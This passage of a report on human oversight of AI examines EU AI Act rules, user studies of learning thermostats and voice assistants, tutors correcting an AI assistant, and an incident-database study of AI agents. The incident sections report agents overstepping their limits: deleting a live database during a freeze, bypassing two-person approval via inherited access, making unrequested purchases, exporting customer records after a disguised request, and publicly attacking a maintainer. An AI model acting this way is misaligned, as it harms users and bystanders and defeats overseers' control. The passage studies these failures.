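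These duties do not apply yet. According to EUR-Lex, the EU's official database of law, amendments made in 2026 set a start date of 2 December 2027 for systems that are high-risk because of their use, such as those that score applicants. For AI in certain regulated products, such as medical devices, the start date is 2 August 2028. Most email assistants and coding agents fall into neither group.

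Article 14 does not require a prompt before each action, and a prompt would not be enough to satisfy it. Yan's participants could refuse every overreach action that reached them, and they felt in control, but they approved between 40% and 67% of these actions, depending on the design. A provider could give overseers the power to override and stop a system without enabling them to notice when they should. A general warning about automation bias is unlikely to solve this problem.

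Regulators have grounds to ask for more because of the word "effectively". To show that its oversight works, a provider could plant wrong outputs during ordinary work and count how many the overseers stop, as Anthropic did to test its prompts. The article does not specify such a test.

The EU's AI Act adds a stronger check for systems that identify people remotely, for instance by their faces. At least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, although EU or national law can make exceptions for policing, migration, border control and asylum. If each person caught 13.6% of errors, as Anthropic's testers did, and their mistakes were independent, the pair would catch about 25%. Trained staff comparing faces may each catch a much larger share than testers reading commands. But their mistakes are unlikely to be independent, because a false match that convinces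 one of them will probably convince the other.

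## What goes wrong when these systems are in everyday use?

Experiments with intelligent interfaces are usually short. Yan's participants supervised their simulated assistant for about 11 minutes, and Hsu and colleagues' participants browsed a Twitter feed for one minute. Experiments this short can show whether someone notices a mistake, but not what they do after months of mistakes, what happens when their family uses the same device, or how it affects a neighbour who never agreed to live next to it. To find out, researchers have interviewed people who live with such systems, read their complaints and collected reports of accidents.

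### A thermostat that learned from a visitor

The Nest, which went on sale in October 2011, was the first mass-market thermostat in the United States to use machine learning. It took about a week to build a heating and cooling schedule from the changes people made to the temperature, and it kept adjusting the schedule afterwards. It also switched to an energy-saving setting if its motion sensor detected nobody for about two hours. For *Learning from a Learning Thermostat*, Yang and Newman (2013) interviewed 23 people in 19 households that had installed a Nest. Ten of the households also kept a diary for three weeks.

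In February 2012 one man told researchers that his Nest thermostat worked well, and a study that ended then would have recorded him as satisfied. By August he was thinking of removing it. His family had turned the temperature down while his pregnant daughter was staying with them, because she disliked the heat, and the Nest then added the lower temperature to its daily schedule. He said he felt he had lost control over it.

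The Nest learned only from when people changed the temperature and by how much, so it could not distinguish habitual changes from those made for a visit. Yang and Newman suggest letting people mark a change as an exception, but they admit that this may be hard to design because people do not always know at the time that a change is exceptional.

Sharing the thermostat made matters worse. One man set the schedule manually because he thought his family chose needlessly high or low temperatures, and he did not want the Nest to learn from their choices. This gave him more control, perhaps at their expense. The study contains little about household members who were not in charge of the thermostat, since Yang and Newman interviewed only the person in charge in 15 of the 19 households. That person was a man in all but one household.

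Another owner found his home at about 80°F because the Nest had treated it as empty while he was working there. He switched off the feature that detects when a home is empty, but still walked past the sensor every hour for six hours to make sure. A week later he discovered that the air conditioning had run all day while he was out, but he left the feature off because he expected it to fail again. In four of the ten diary households, the Nest wasted energy at least once by failing to detect that everyone had left.

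Most owners still liked the Nest, largely because they could change the temperature from a phone. Nine participants, many of whom kept regular hours, thought it remembered their settings well enough, while eight thought it learned badly. Owners who watched their energy records were the most confident that they were saving energy, but most people became less attentive once the schedule had settled.

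### Asking for less

People can also adapt to an unreliable system by asking it to do less. For *Like Having a Really bad PA*, Luger and Sellen interviewed 14 regular users of the voice assistants Siri, Google Now and Cortana between November 2014 and February 2015. Half said they did not know what their assistant could do. Nearly all had started by playing with it, such as by asking for jokes, and its prepared replies made it seem cleverer than it was. When it failed at something they needed, most tried two to six times. One user eventually concluded, "you're always going to be rubbish". Many ended up using their assistants mainly for simple jobs such as reminders and weather forecasts.

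All 14 users checked the screen for complex tasks. This largely defeated the purpose of a voice assistant, because they mostly used theirs while cycling, driving or looking after children. Less technical users also tended to blame themselves for failures, so a company that waits for complaints may hear little from the people who struggle most. The sample leaves out anyone who had given up on voice assistants.

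Interviews are also limited because many people don't know when they are dealing with an algorithm and don't use the word. A study Eiband describes therefore began with complaints in 45,448 existing reviews of Facebook, Netflix, Google Maps and Google Assistant. The researchers sorted the reviews with software and by hand, then presented the problems they found to 286 people in a survey.

People asked for control more than for explanations. Drivers objected when Google Maps changed their route during a trip. Some people avoided the intelligent component, for example by visiting friends' Facebook pages instead of reading the feed. Netflix users complained that a thumbs up or down could not express what they thought of a film. Reviews, too, contain only the problems people noticed, and a driver whom Google Maps sends along a slower road may never find out.

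Language models have since removed many of these frustrations. When one of Luger and Sellen's participants asked Siri about today's weather and then about tomorrow's, it offered to search the web for "what about tomorrow". Current assistants handle such follow-up questions easily, and people no longer have to speak in keywords. But earlier users learned what not to ask from obvious failures like this one, and a language model's fluent wrong answers give people fewer such signals. People who are unsure what an assistant can do may now ask too much of it as well as too little. Luger and Sellen's participants worried about ringing the wrong person, but agents can now make more damaging mistakes, such as deleting an inbox.

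### Corrections with no visible effect

Owners of Nest thermostats and users of voice assistants often could not tell whether the system was learning from them. One Nest owner deleted the temporary settings the thermostat had memorised, found that it then stopped learning, and assumed this was his fault. People whose job is to correct an AI system can also have trouble telling whether it is learning from them.

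In *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work*, Faas, Dargasz and colleagues (2026) followed eight tutors for three months on a university statistics course, where 159 students used an AI assistant to work through exercises. Each week, each tutor had to review at least five of the students' conversations with the assistant and give feedback on how it should have behaved. The researchers observed the tutors' weekly meetings, held two workshops and gave out four questionnaires.

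At the first workshop, after six weeks, seven of the eight tutors questioned whether their feedback had any effect. It had none yet, because the lecturer wanted to check its quality before letting it change what students saw. In week nine the researchers used the feedback to revise the assistant's instructions, mainly to make its explanations shorter and its hints less revealing. They also added features to the tutors' interface, including a filter for choosing conversations, comments on the tutors' feedback, and a page for sharing interesting cases.

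The tutors liked the filter and the sharing page, and seven of the eight rated their mastery of the task higher than before. But at the second workshop, all eight were still unsure whether their feedback mattered. The assistant had changed only once, so the better interface had few effects of their feedback to display. One tutor resorted to writing corrections for the AI in a message box meant for students.

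The tutors also had no shared standard for judging the assistant. One tutor realised they had objected to something in one conversation and to its opposite in another. Faas and colleagues argue that an interface can reveal such disagreements, but that somebody still has to decide how the assistant should behave.

The study covered eight tutors and only about three weeks of the new interface, too little to establish how common these problems are. It also did not measure how many of the assistant's mistakes the tutors caught. But it lasted long enough for the work to become a chore, and the tutors mentioned it less and less in their meetings. People who suspect that nobody uses their corrections have little reason to make them carefully.

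### Eighteen guidelines

Designers have had general advice on many of these problems since 2019. Amershi, Weld and colleagues (2019), in *Guidelines for Human-AI Interaction*, collected 168 recommendations from industry, the press and research, and condensed them into 18 guidelines. Eric Horvitz was one of the authors, and eight of the guidelines correspond to principles in his 1999 paper. They fall into four stages:

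| Stage | Guidelines | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Initially | 2 | Make clear what the system can do, and how well. |
| During interaction | 4 | Choose a good moment to act or interrupt. |
| When wrong | 5 | Make it easy to dismiss or correct the system. |
| Over time | 7 | Show how the user's actions will affect later behaviour. |

A Nest that followed the last example would have warned the family that turning the temperature down for their visitor might also lower it on later days.

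Eleven members of the team first tried a draft of 20 guidelines on 13 products, looking for places where each product followed or broke them, and merged or dropped some as a result. Next, 49 design practitioners tested the remaining 18 on 20 popular products, such as navigation apps and music recommenders. The team then reworded the unclear guidelines and had experts review the changes.

These tests show that the guidelines apply to many kinds of product, but not that following them reduces errors or helps users catch more of them. Microsoft's *Guidelines for Human-AI Interaction* still offers the guidelines to designers, with a workbook and a library of examples.

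### Twelve kinds of failure

When the guidelines appeared, most intelligent systems made suggestions and left the user to act on them. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) adapts the guidelines' stages to study what goes wrong as systems do more by themselves. The researchers searched two public databases of reported AI incidents, the AIAAIC repository and the AI Incident Database, which together held 3,754 records. After removing duplicates and cases that did not fit, they kept 695 incidents from 2016 to 2026.

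Wang and colleagues use "agent" broadly, so their incidents also involve chatbots, voice assistants and image generators. They classed 453 incidents as low autonomy, meaning a person took part at every step. In the other 242, the system took the lead while people delegated, approved or watched. They grouped the incidents into 12 kinds of failure. They merged the "initially" stage into "during interaction" because people can remain unsure throughout a task what an agent is and what it can do.

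| Stage | Kind of failure | What happens | Low autonomy | High autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| During interaction | Unclear agent role | People do not know that they are dealing with an AI, or in what capacity it acts. | 63 | 25 |
| | Unclear provenance | They cannot tell where information came from or whether anyone checked it. | 184 | 40 |
| | Limited visibility | They cannot see what the system is doing, has done or will do. | 19 | 19 |
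| | Insufficient control | They cannot easily pause, redirect or restrict it. | 45 | 36 |
| | Boundary violation | It does more, or reaches further, than they asked. | 170 | 91 |
| When wrong | Failure goes undetected | Nobody notices an error before it affects later actions or other people. | 114 | 38 |
| | No timely intervention | People see the problem but have no time to prevent its effect. | 6 | 54 |
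| | Intervention or handoff failure | They try to stop the system or hand over to a human, and it does not work. | 25 | 17 |
| | No effective repair | They cannot undo or correct the result. | 22 | 20 |
| Over time | Accumulated behavioural drift | The system moves away from its role or from what users want. | 43 | 13 |
| | Overextension of delegated authority | Permission for one purpose carries over to others. | 16 | 28 |
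| | Unhealthy dependency | People come to rely on the system for support, judgement or work they used to manage themselves. | 49 | 5 |

One incident can involve several kinds of failure, so the counts add up to more than 695.

All 12 kinds of problem occurred with both chatbots and more autonomous agents, but often in different forms. When a chatbot violates a boundary, the violation might stay within the conversation. Snapchat's My AI, for example, told a user that it had no access to the user's location and then named the nearest McDonald's. An agent can also act outside the conversation. When a journalist asked OpenAI's agent Operator to find cheap eggs, it bought a dozen for about $31.

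Undetected errors also differ in how far they spread. The consulting firm Deloitte gave the Australian government a A$440,000 report with invented references, which an academic noticed after publication. An agent from the website builder Lovable wrote a login check that blocked authorised users and admitted unauthorised ones. More than 170 apps went online with this flaw.

Boundary violations, in which a system exceeded its instructions, made up about 38% of the reported incidents at each level of autonomy. Failures that left people no time to intervene made up 22% of the high-autonomy incidents, in which the system was acting by itself, and about 1% of the others.

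The failures that develop over time are the hardest to reproduce in an experiment. Over three weeks, customers talked a Claude agent that ran an office vending business into giving its stock away. In many cases of dependency, people became attached to a chatbot. One lawsuit alleges that a Character.AI companion fuelled the "obsessive attachment" of a 14-year-old boy who died by suicide. Dependency can also take the form of inattention. A Tesla driver who had used Autopilot for months died when the car drove under a lorry. Autopilot was on for 37 minutes of that trip, and his hands were on the wheel for 25 seconds of that time, despite 13 warnings.

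### Replit and Kiro

In July 2025 a company founder was using the coding agent of Replit, a software development platform. He had declared a freeze and repeatedly told the agent not to change anything, but it deleted the company's live database. He found out afterwards. The agent then reported that it had acted "without permission during an active code and action freeze".

Wang and colleagues class this as insufficient control. The founder's freeze, like Summer Yue's order to wait for her approval, was only an instruction to the model.

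Amazon's cloud business, AWS, did enforce a limit, normally requiring two people to approve changes to live systems. But in December 2025 Amazon's coding agent Kiro, assigned to fix a bug, inherited an engineer's elevated access, which let it bypass this rule. Kiro's fix was to delete the environment it was working on and rebuild it, which took an AWS service in mainland China offline for about 13 hours. Amazon tightened its review requirements only after this disruption, which was at least the second of its kind within months.

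Wang and colleagues classify the case as overextended authority, which they group with failures that develop over time. But Kiro's permissions were already too broad when it started the job, and nothing in their account suggests that they grew gradually. An enforced limit therefore protects people only if someone checks that it still applies when an agent uses a person's access.

### How much depends on deployment?

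Wang and colleagues conclude that what people can know, see, stop and undo depends on how an agent is deployed as well as on the model inside it. If Operator had only been able to report what it found, for example, the journalist would have got a list of egg prices. If it had needed his approval before paying, he could have refused the purchase. Read-only access to the live database would have kept Replit's agent from breaking the founder's freeze.

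This is hard to dispute for stopping and undoing. But the incidents cannot show how much deployment matters compared with the model. The database would also have survived if the model had obeyed the freeze. To find out, researchers would have to give the same model the same task in different deployments. Wang and colleagues recommend this but have not done it.

Wang and colleagues' data do not support their further claim that reducing an agent's autonomy changes the form of its failures instead of preventing them. They found every kind of failure at both low and high autonomy, but a less autonomous system might still fail a tenth as often. About two-thirds of the incidents involved low autonomy, which they acknowledge may have shaped the 12 categories. Because most high-autonomy incidents are recent, the comparison is also partly between older and newer products.

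Their warning about approval steps is better supported. An agent at a financial firm exported 45,000 customer records after someone disguised the request as routine administration. The export required no approval, and the firm's log recorded it only after the data had gone. A product can ask for approval many times a day and still not ask before the action that matters most.

### People who never used the agent

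The people who lost AWS service in China had never dealt with the agent Kiro. Explanations, settings and approval prompts could not have helped them, because these are available only to the person using the agent.

In another incident, an agent testing what it could do in a gym's booking system removed another member from a waiting list. When its user asked it to restore the member's place, it replied that it could not. An approval prompt might have prevented the removal, but the user would have been deciding on behalf of a stranger. In a third case, a volunteer who maintained a software project rejected code because an AI agent had written it. The agent looked him up and published a post accusing him of discriminatory gatekeeping.

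Simpler devices have also disturbed people who did not own them. A man in Germany was away from home when his Amazon Alexa began playing loud music at two in the morning. He could not stop it from his phone, so his neighbours called the police, who went in and unplugged it.

Laboratory studies usually miss harm to people other than the user, because they recruit only users. Incident reports capture some of it, since neighbours and volunteers can complain. But the gym member who lost a place on the waiting list may never have learned why.

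### What incident databases leave out

An incident enters these databases only after someone has noticed it and made it public. Wang and colleagues expect the records to over-represent severe cases, consumer products and stories from the English-language press. Companies seldom publicise failures they catch internally. Undetected failures are probably the most under-reported, since even the 152 in the study were recorded only because somebody eventually detected them.

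The databases are incomplete even for public incidents. The researchers compared 36 entries with "agent" in the title and found that only six incidents appeared in both databases. When they checked 280 of the records their own search had passed over, 23 belonged in the study, which suggests that the databases held roughly 230 more. All 23 fitted the existing categories, so the categories are more dependable than the counts. The researchers copied the databases in June 2026, before agents deleted the developer's 48,000 files and William Baude's law notes.

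The databases also cannot show how risky a product is, because they record incidents but not the number of users. Suppose one assistant has 30 recorded incidents among a million users, and another has 10 among 10,000. The first has three times as many incidents, but the second has about 33 times as many per user.

The most serious gap for interface designers is that the records seldom describe what the user could see and do. Neither database has a field for the system's level of autonomy, the number of actions since a person was last involved, whether there was an approval step, or whether anyone could undo the result. Without these details, a designer reading about a deleted database cannot tell whether a clearer prompt would have prevented the deletion. Wang and colleagues recommend recording them. Calculating incident rates would also require companies to publish how many tasks their agents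 carry out.
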